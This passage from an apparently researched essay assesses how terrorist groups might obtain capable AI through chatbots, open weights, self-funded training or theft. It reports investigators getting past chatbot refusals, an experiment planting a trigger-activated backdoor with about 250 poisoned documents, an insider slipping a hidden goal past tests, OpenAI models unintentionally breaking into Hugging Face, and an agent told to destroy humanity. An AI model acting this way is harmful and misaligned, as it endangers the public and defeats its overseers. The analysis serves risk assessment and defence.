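A group can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, a middle option between subscribing to a model and building one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such models will be very attractive to violent groups because they are free, run on fairly simple devices and are outside the control of the leading laboratories. Its author discloses a commercial interest, having co-founded a firm that sells safety infrastructure to AI companies. His argument is still a good one, because nobody can ban a user from running a model stored on their own laptop.

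The study's witnesses described using chatbots. Two of the developers they named, Meta and DeepSeek, also release model weights for anyone to download, but there's no report that either faction downloaded them. The factions had little reason to do so while the hosted models mostly answered their requests. A model small enough to run on a laptop in 2024 was much worse than the hosted ones, and running a large one would have required machines and steady power in a war zone.

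This could change if companies became much better at refusing requests and banning users. Ackerman suggests that groups build technology when they can't get it from anyone else, but a banned group could more easily try another company first, and then a downloaded model. Stricter hosted services would therefore be more likely to push groups towards open-weight models than towards training their own. That would still help somewhat, because the downloaded model would usually be less capable.

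### Whether the chatbots give dangerous answers

Boko Haram's former members had no way to measure how much the chatbots helped. Other researchers have tested the models directly.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible information for an attack. Two gave information about explosives and two about attacking the electrical grid, including specific targets and timing. Getting the information took less than twelve hours in each case. In every case, the safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's investigators got past them.

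GAO confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were viable. It also says that none of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's summary doesn't describe a comparison group of investigators working with only a search engine, so it's hard to know how much of the speed came from AI. To carry out a plan, somebody would still have had to get the materials, build the device and avoid arrest.

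Tech Against Terrorism has tested many more models, with simpler questions. In July 2026 it published a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for measuring how models respond to attempted terrorist misuse. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* reports that across 27 leading models, about a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 graded responses, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. The models refused 57 percent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If both figures come from the same set of responses, roughly one in ten neither refused nor gave usable help. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request.

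CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that, in the October results, three in five of more than 130 models failed the test. Some of the prompts began with "I am a terrorist". A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100, or if it gives one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse hundreds of other requests and still fail. This is a reasonable standard for a safety test, because one answer might be all an attacker needs, but failing doesn't mean that a model usually helps terrorists.

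The July figure is the better guide to a typical conversation, but it covers only single questions. A trained unit can ask again or try a different model, so it would probably get help more often than one time in three. GAO's investigators, who kept trying after refusals, succeeded with every platform they tested.

### Whether the answers make people more capable

Most of these tests assess only the chatbot's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory with AI's help. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps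 for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and nobody taught the participants how to do them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful.

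Safeguards can't explain this result, because the researchers had arranged for the models' safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, to be off. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't easily notice. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits what Danzig said about Aum's biologists, who lacked a hands-on feel for bacteria, because people can pick up more of that feel by watching someone work than by reading.

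AI may still have helped. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

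The range is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The trial is decent evidence against an enormous effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

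### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. GAO and Tech Against Terrorism asked whether a model will provide dangerous information, and found that it often will, especially if the user persists. Hong and colleagues asked whether such information makes a beginner competent at difficult laboratory work, and found that in 2025 it didn't for most beginners.

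Boko Haram's AI units had an advantage over the students in Boston because many of their members already knew the work. A bomb-maker can tell when an answer about explosives is nonsense, and he has the materials to test it. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about biology, that experts can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, while novices may not recognise an incorrect answer. So it's quite possible that AI improved Boko Haram's bombs, as former members say, even though the trial found that it didn't turn students into virologists. AI probably helps a competent group more than an incompetent one, at least for now.

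The motorcycle story fits this too. If the account is right, the chatbot explained how to jump a trench, but doing it also took tacit knowledge, and 18 people died learning it.

Some researchers doubt that AI makes much difference. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, argues that there is limited evidence that AI has significantly improved terrorists' operational capability. Juelich's study, published two months later, shows that a terrorist group used AI far more systematically than sceptics had assumed. The study did not measure capability, so it doesn't refute the sceptics on that point.

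A bigger problem for the sceptics is that all this evidence comes from models less capable than the best now on sale. Boko Haram's recorded use is mostly from 2023 and 2024. The participants in Boston started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. GAO tested the models that the four platforms offered in spring 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because later tools make fewer of the errors that held people back. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect, although people would still need to practise with real cells.

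Boko Haram had experienced fighters and weapons before it had any chatbot. A small sect with neither could buy the same subscription and get the same answers, but would have much more trouble using them. Predictions about a first major AI-enabled attack, such as the nine in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, therefore depend heavily on which group is using the AI.

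## DeepSeek: what a capable model costs

A subscription costs a group very little, but the developer keeps control of the model. A group that wants full control has to train its own, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is the best guide to what a private patron would have to pay. DeepSeek isn't an extremist group, but its founder's hedge fund financed it for its first three years without outside investors, which is roughly how a rich sect would have to fund a model.

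### A laboratory with a patron

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to trade, so it was buying AI chips before it created DeepSeek. It bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020, according to NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, or in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Both dates are before the United States restricted exports of these chips to China. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors couldn't see a business model.

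Nineteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. In DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models. GPT-4o was seven months old by then, as Patel and colleagues point out, so Liang had funded a model slightly behind the frontier.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek became famous for how little its V3 model seemed to have cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training ran on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export rules. It took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

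The $2 price is still realistic. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses the same figure and describes it as close to this year's median on-demand price for the chip used in that project.

Nearly all of the chip-hours went into pre-training, the text-prediction stage. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, took only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. That low cost would help a group that cares more about a model's outlook than its intelligence. But the figure probably leaves out the cost of making another DeepSeek model, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

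DeepSeek said that the $5.576 million excluded its earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues compare treating it as the full cost to mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. They also think it had about 150 employees and access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer.

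These are outsiders' estimates, and Patel and colleagues are confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Even $500 million is about 90 times the famous figure.

Other companies show a similar gap. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examines three developers' spending on computing for research and development. The final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These developers therefore spent roughly four to ten times as much on computing as their final runs cost, excluding wages.

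A sect that copied known methods might do better than this, since it could skip experiments others had already done. MiniMax, which is well behind OpenAI, spent a larger share on final runs. Z.ai is also behind OpenAI but didn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

By 2026, Liang's own money was no longer enough. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, including around 20 billion ($3 billion) from Liang himself. He reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's only interest was making its models more intelligent. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that a second round in October raised another $15.8 billion from nearly 30 investors, with 27 percent coming from the state. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors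 in New Fundraiser* found in company records that Tencent and China Mobile were among the investors. One patron could pay for DeepSeek's rise, but keeping up has required the kind of investors who would not fund an apocalyptic sect.

### What the frontier costs in 2026

The largest training run that outsiders have been able to estimate is xAI's for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

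The true record is probably higher, since companies publish little about their newest models. In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that training costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year. If costs have grown at that rate since Grok 4, someone has already spent more than $1 billion on a single run.

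Total spending is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, which a sect wouldn't need to do. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres.

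Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, more than 700 times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

### What Aum's billion would buy

Japanese officials valued Aum Shinrikyo's assets at about $1 billion in 1995. The US consumer price index rose from an average of about 152 that year to about 325 by the end of 2025, so those assets would be worth about $2.1 billion in late-2025 dollars, or about $2.2 billion after another year of inflation.

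The $2.2 billion figure overstates Aum's wealth in today's money, because most of that wealth was in Japan. Since 1995, Japanese prices have risen far less than American ones and the yen has lost much of its value, so the same calculation in yen would probably give less than $1 billion. Much of the money was also tied up in land and in inventory for the computer business. The $2.2 billion is best read as the budget of a hypothetical sect as rich as Aum appeared to be, with all its wealth in cash.

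We can use Denain and Wu's formula to work out how much training a budget buys. A chip like DeepSeek's can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In practice, developers get perhaps 15 to 35 percent of that during pre-training, so we assume 25 percent. At that rate, a chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations per hour, and at $2 per chip-hour each dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. The last column of the table assumes the sect has to spend as much on experiments as the three companies did.

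| Budget | Chip-hours | Calculations, if one run uses everything | Left for the final run after experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | $1 million to $2.3 million |
| $100 million | 50 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | $10 million to $23 million |
| $2.2 billion | 1.1 billion | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | $210 million to $500 million |

With $10 million, the sect would do better to adapt somebody else's model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours used by several such projects. One adapted a small Google model with nine billion weights to Southeast Asian languages in 1,350 chip-hours, which would cost $2,700 at our price. A version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama in the same series took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000.

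Reinforcement learning, the most likely way to give a model a lasting goal, costs more but is still affordable. MiniMax spent $530,000 on this stage for its M1 model, running 512 chips for three weeks. A sect with $10 million could pay for more than fifteen failed attempts at that price.

The same $10 million could also pay for one training run from scratch on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2 or Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Epoch AI estimates that each took a little over 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. But the first attempt would have to work, and the sect would have no money left for staff.

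The sect could spend $100 million and end up with a model similar to ones it could have downloaded for free. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to company comments that Epoch AI cites, but Anthropic already had the researchers and years of earlier experiments. If the sect had to run its own experiments, it would have $10 million to $23 million for the final training run. That is enough for 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ calculations, about the scale of several open-weight models from the past year.

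With the whole $2.2 billion, the sect could just about afford a training run that cost as much as Grok 4's. By our formula, it would get less than half as many calculations as Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The result might resemble a good model from 2025, or be better if the sect had learned from newer research. Alternatively, the sect could buy the hardware that DeepSeek was estimated to have in early 2025 and pay for most of the electricity and upkeep, provided its 150 engineers worked without pay. At the frontier, $2.2 billion would cover Anthropic's computing bill for about three weeks, or 6 percent of the cost of a gigawatt data centre.

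### Armed movements' incomes

The Islamic State is one of the few armed movements that could have considered the larger budgets. ICSR estimated that it took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014. Hezbollah was receiving about $700 million a year from Iran in 2018, according to the US Treasury. In 2024, the Treasury put the income of al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, at more than $100 million a year, which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing every day.

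None of these groups could put its whole income into a model. The Islamic State's arms committee had just over $1 million a month, excluding raw materials. A year of that would have paid for about two training runs like DeepSeek-V3's, but no experiments or engineers. The same money could instead have paid for dozens of adaptations of a large open-weight model, and al-Shabaab could easily afford one. So the second of the five conditions, paying for the system, excludes nearly all organised groups if they want to build a frontier model, but very few if they start from an existing model.

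### How far behind a free model is

How much capability a group gives up by downloading a model depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In 2026, the usual estimate is four to eight months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that these models lagged by an average of four months on its general capability index between January and May. The difference in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

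The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to five months behind on a set of narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

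The estimates differ partly because a model can be closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others. They also compare a group's best free option with models that anyone can buy, so they are little guide to what the developers are using internally. A delay of eight months would hardly matter to a group that writes propaganda, but it would matter more to hackers, since the companies they attack may already be using the newer model to find their own weaknesses.

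In October, Epoch AI reported that, for about $1,000 per release, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

### Why costs fall and rise at the same time

The price of a given level of AI capability falls quickly because chips improve and developers find better training methods. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability by three quarters each year, and note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks progress is even faster.

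Together, these rates would cut the cost of training a model with a given capability to about a sixth each year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two. This is a rough calculation, since nobody can measure progress in methods very precisely, but the cost is clearly falling.

The cost of running a model of a given quality also falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the most advanced models within a year of those models' release.

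The leading companies spend these savings on bigger training runs, and the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If companies use five times as much computing each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, the cost grows about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI reports.

A patron with a steady $100 million a year would therefore get a better model every year while falling further behind the leaders. How much that matters depends on the patron's aims. If an AI could do catastrophic harm once it reached some fixed level of capability, small groups will eventually be able to afford one, but only after large developers have built such systems and governments have had some time to see what they can do. If the harm depends on outwitting defenders who have better AI, falling prices will help these groups much less.

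Large training runs are also becoming more common. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A group seeking a model to copy, or an engineer who has worked on one, will have far more options.

### Researchers who can work anywhere

Money alone doesn't get a group the engineers it needs, because engineers with well-paid alternatives have little reason to join a sect that might get them arrested. DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, and it advertised unlimited access to tens of thousands of chips. American companies can pay far more. Epoch AI estimates revenue of about $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses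 of $100 million.

However, DeepSeek didn't rely on famous researchers. It hired only in China, often straight from leading universities, and gave little weight to credentials. Aum recruited similar people. A sect with a few dozen able graduates among its believers would be better placed than one that had to advertise, but it would still lack anyone who had trained a large model.

AI itself may reduce the shortage. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, researchers directed AI agents through a month of computational biology for $7,703, more than half of it spent on chips. The researchers knew the subject, so the agents were not equivalent to a research team that a group could hire, but they cost much less than 150 engineers.

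### Chips, clouds and the law

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. The rules slowed DeepSeek less than one might expect, partly because High-Flyer had bought chips so early and partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that the current rules allowed. The rules also mainly target countries, so a sect in Texas or Tokyo that no government had listed as terrorist could buy chips like any other customer. The Biden administration announced wider limits on chip sales around the world in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May, before they took effect.

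A group could also rent the chips. Cloud companies check who is paying, and an order for 2,000 chips over two months would normally involve a conversation with a salesperson. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, but it had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The rule would not have covered an American sect, and a foreign one could have ordered through a company of its own, as the Islamic State's buyers did with drone parts.

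The law on terrorist financing is much stricter once it applies. Under US law, anyone who knowingly gives a designated foreign terrorist organisation money, training, expert advice or almost any other service can go to prison for up to 20 years. A UN Security Council resolution from 2001 also requires every country to freeze terrorists' assets. These rules would make it very hard for al-Shabaab to rent a cluster under its own name, or to hire an engineer who recognised the group.

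But a government has to recognise the danger first. The United States designated Aum a terrorist organisation in October 1997, more than two years after the subway attack. A sect that hadn't yet hurt anyone could hire staff and rent computing power openly. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The $10 million training run in the table would fall below that threshold.

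The last obstacle is the site, which becomes harder to arrange as the sect's ambitions grow. Epoch AI describes a data centre that has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and draws 1.1 gigawatts. At that rate, the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 would need about 3 megawatts, roughly as much as 3,000 American homes, and would fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A gigawatt site needs as much electricity as a million homes, takes years to build and requires a power company's cooperation, and nobody could build one in secret.

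## Leaked and stolen models

A finished model is a set of files. A group that obtained the files could run the model without paying to train it, and no company could cut off its access. The files for one model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, have already leaked.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It said it would share the weights only with researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that about a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. One user asked Meta to add the link to its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

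Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta that June. They thought its vetting had been minimal, and complained that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In the letter, they warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023).

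Within weeks of LLaMA's release, a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. The team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta, but the 4chan users who turned LLaMA into racist caricatures did so without permission. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that bad actors will use a leaked model while conscientious researchers respect the developer's copyright. It still concludes that openness does more good than harm.

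Most people who used the leaked model were ordinary developers, who liked it because it was free and very good for its time. According to Fortune (2024), two of Meta's research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then pushed for a wide release of the next version. Meta openly released Llama 2, a better model than the leaked one, that July, within five months of the leak.

In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. Its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, because the developers had already given the files to outsiders.

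### What a leak is worth today

LLaMA was valuable in 2023 because the free alternatives were much worse. A group can now download an open-weight model that is only four to eight months behind the frontier, so stealing an ordinary commercial model would give it a lead of only about that long. A group that just wants to write leaflets or sermons has no reason to steal one.

Stealing a model makes more sense if its developer considers it too dangerous to sell. The group would then have a model that nobody can buy or download, and a lead of several months might be enough for one large cyberattack. But unlike downloading an open-weight model, which nobody investigates, stealing one from a leading AI company would bring in the FBI and probably several intelligence agencies.

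### RAND's classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting secret models. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and cites real examples of most of them being used against other targets.

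RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the classes.

| Class | Size of a typical operation | Examples | Level needed |
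|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
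| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

A rich sect or a large armed movement would belong in OC3 at best. Aum had far more than $1 million, but money alone doesn't move a group up to OC4, where attackers can also intercept communications and have a government's legal protection. The Islamic State had neither, even though it governed territory. Boko Haram's AI units would probably fall into OC1 or OC2, since they needed foreign trainers to show them how to use a chatbot.

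A weaker group could try to hire hackers to steal a model, or buy a stolen copy. In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a forum debate about whether someone malicious could take over a very powerful AI, one participant said he wouldn't hire a hacker to steal it because the hacker might keep it. His concern is reasonable for an AI that could conquer the world, but it applies less to today's models, because criminals who had stolen one could sell a copy and keep their own.

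The original post in that debate points out that a malicious group might break into buildings or threaten staff, which ordinary cybercriminals usually consider too risky. Aum did break into companies, and its members were willing to go to prison for Asahara. RAND's classes don't capture this willingness very well, because they measure staff, time, money and access, but not how much an attacker is prepared to lose.

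### How well the companies protect their models

In 2024, RAND thought that no company could reach security level 5 (SL5) with a model connected to the internet, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. SL5 is meant to defend against the most capable states, so a sect's chances of stealing a model depend much more on whether companies have reached SL3.

Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't publish their security level. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. She stressed that this was her own estimate. If she is right, the companies' protection becomes unreliable at about the level of an OC3 group. RAND also warns that SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest risks at that level.

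According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for releasing these models therefore depended partly on keeping extremists from getting the weights. The companies said their security was good enough, but the article questions this. Anthropic's security standard at the time covered terrorist organisations and most criminals, but not sophisticated insiders.

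A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. A report from hired testers who tried and failed to break in is stronger evidence than a company's own statement that it can stop terrorists.

AI may also be making attackers more capable. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI hadn't intended them to. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that this was foreseeable because tests and expert assessments already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. RAND's OC3 assumes ten experienced professionals, but if a model can do much of their work, a group with two or three might manage an operation of the same size. AI companies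 can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses first.

### Known thefts and intrusions

An employee committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology.

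A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help the Chinese government. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he got one day less than a year in prison. A sentence like that wouldn't stop someone who expects the world to end, though it might worry an engineer with a career to protect.

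Ding took instructions for running thousands of chips, which would have been nearly useless to a sect with no chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the general point that stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, while stolen know-how is valuable only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it. They mention an exception for methods of improving a finished model, which are fairly cheap to apply. A small team could use stolen methods of this kind on a model it had downloaded for free.

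Another incident, in April 2026, involved Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because it was so good at hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and they had been using Mythos regularly since then, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

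The forum members could use Mythos but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still lock them out. But it's worrying that a handful of curious people reached one of the world's most closely guarded models on its first day, because a terrorist group could have done the same with only one sympathiser whose job gave them access.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* adds a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most of the serious state attacks they knew about had never become public. A sect would probably be worse than a state at hiding a theft and more likely to boast about it.

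### What a thief would still need

RAND lists only two requirements for using stolen weights: computers and the model's architecture, which describes how the weights fit together. Engineers can sometimes work out the architecture from the weights.

A rich group could afford the computers needed to run a leaked or stolen model. The largest models take up terabytes, and the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 hold 80 gigabytes each, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them just to fit in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, 25 chips would cost $50 an hour, or about $440,000 a year running nonstop. Al-Shabaab could easily pay that, but it would still have to rent or buy the chips without being noticed.

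Finding engineers is a bigger difficulty. Free software exists for running the popular open-weight models because thousands of people want to run them. A secret model might have an unusual design that this software doesn't support, and the thief couldn't ask for help on a public forum. One or two good engineers could probably solve this, but they would have to be willing to work on a stolen model for extremists.

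The thief also gets no updates, so the group would keep the old model while the developer's customers moved to a better one within months. To catch up, it would have to steal again from a company that now expected a theft. The group would therefore have to use the stolen model quickly, and groups like Aum have not been good at using difficult technology quickly and with a sound plan.

A stolen model also comes with the character its developer trained into it. The group could fine-tune it, but would then face the same problems as with a free model. So theft could give the group a capable system, but the group would still have to train its own aim into it.

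### The believer on the staff

An insider who shared a sect's beliefs and worked on training might not only copy files but also try to influence what the model learned. If that worked, the company would unknowingly pay for an AI that served the sect's aims.

A group could plausibly get such a person into a company, since Aum had members at major electronics firms. A believer who behaves normally at work is hard to spot, and an existing employee might be converted years after passing any background check. But few jobs would be senior enough. A sceptic in the forum debate guessed that a few hundred people in the world had any real chance of getting control of a very advanced AI. Nobody has counted them, but there must be far fewer of them than people who work in AI.

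The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limiting access also does little to stop somebody from tampering with the training data, a threat RAND left out of its study.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on tampering with training data. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included a small number of documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016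 percent of the data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to tamper with.

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, so this result may make tampering look easier than it is. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears, and it doesn't need to understand anything or make a choice to produce gibberish. The researchers said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Their biggest model was about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

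A planted goal would have to affect the model's behavior in thousands of situations the insider never thought of, and survive all the later training that makes the model a helpful assistant. The experiment showed nothing close to that. A hidden trigger could let a saboteur break a company's product at a chosen moment, but it would do very little for a sect that wanted a model to serve its aims.

Even Musk, who could give orders openly, had trouble getting the opinions he wanted from Grok. A secret believer would have to train a goal into a model without explaining to colleagues why the data had changed, and without running the many tests needed to check whether it had worked. But if he succeeded, the company's own tests might not reveal the hidden goal, because nobody has a reliable way to look for one.

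## ChaosGPT and the people who want AI to replace humanity

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and posted videos of its work on YouTube. The agent achieved almost nothing. Some people with much better access to AI also think that machines may or should replace humanity, though they usually have something much gentler in mind.

### How ChaosGPT worked

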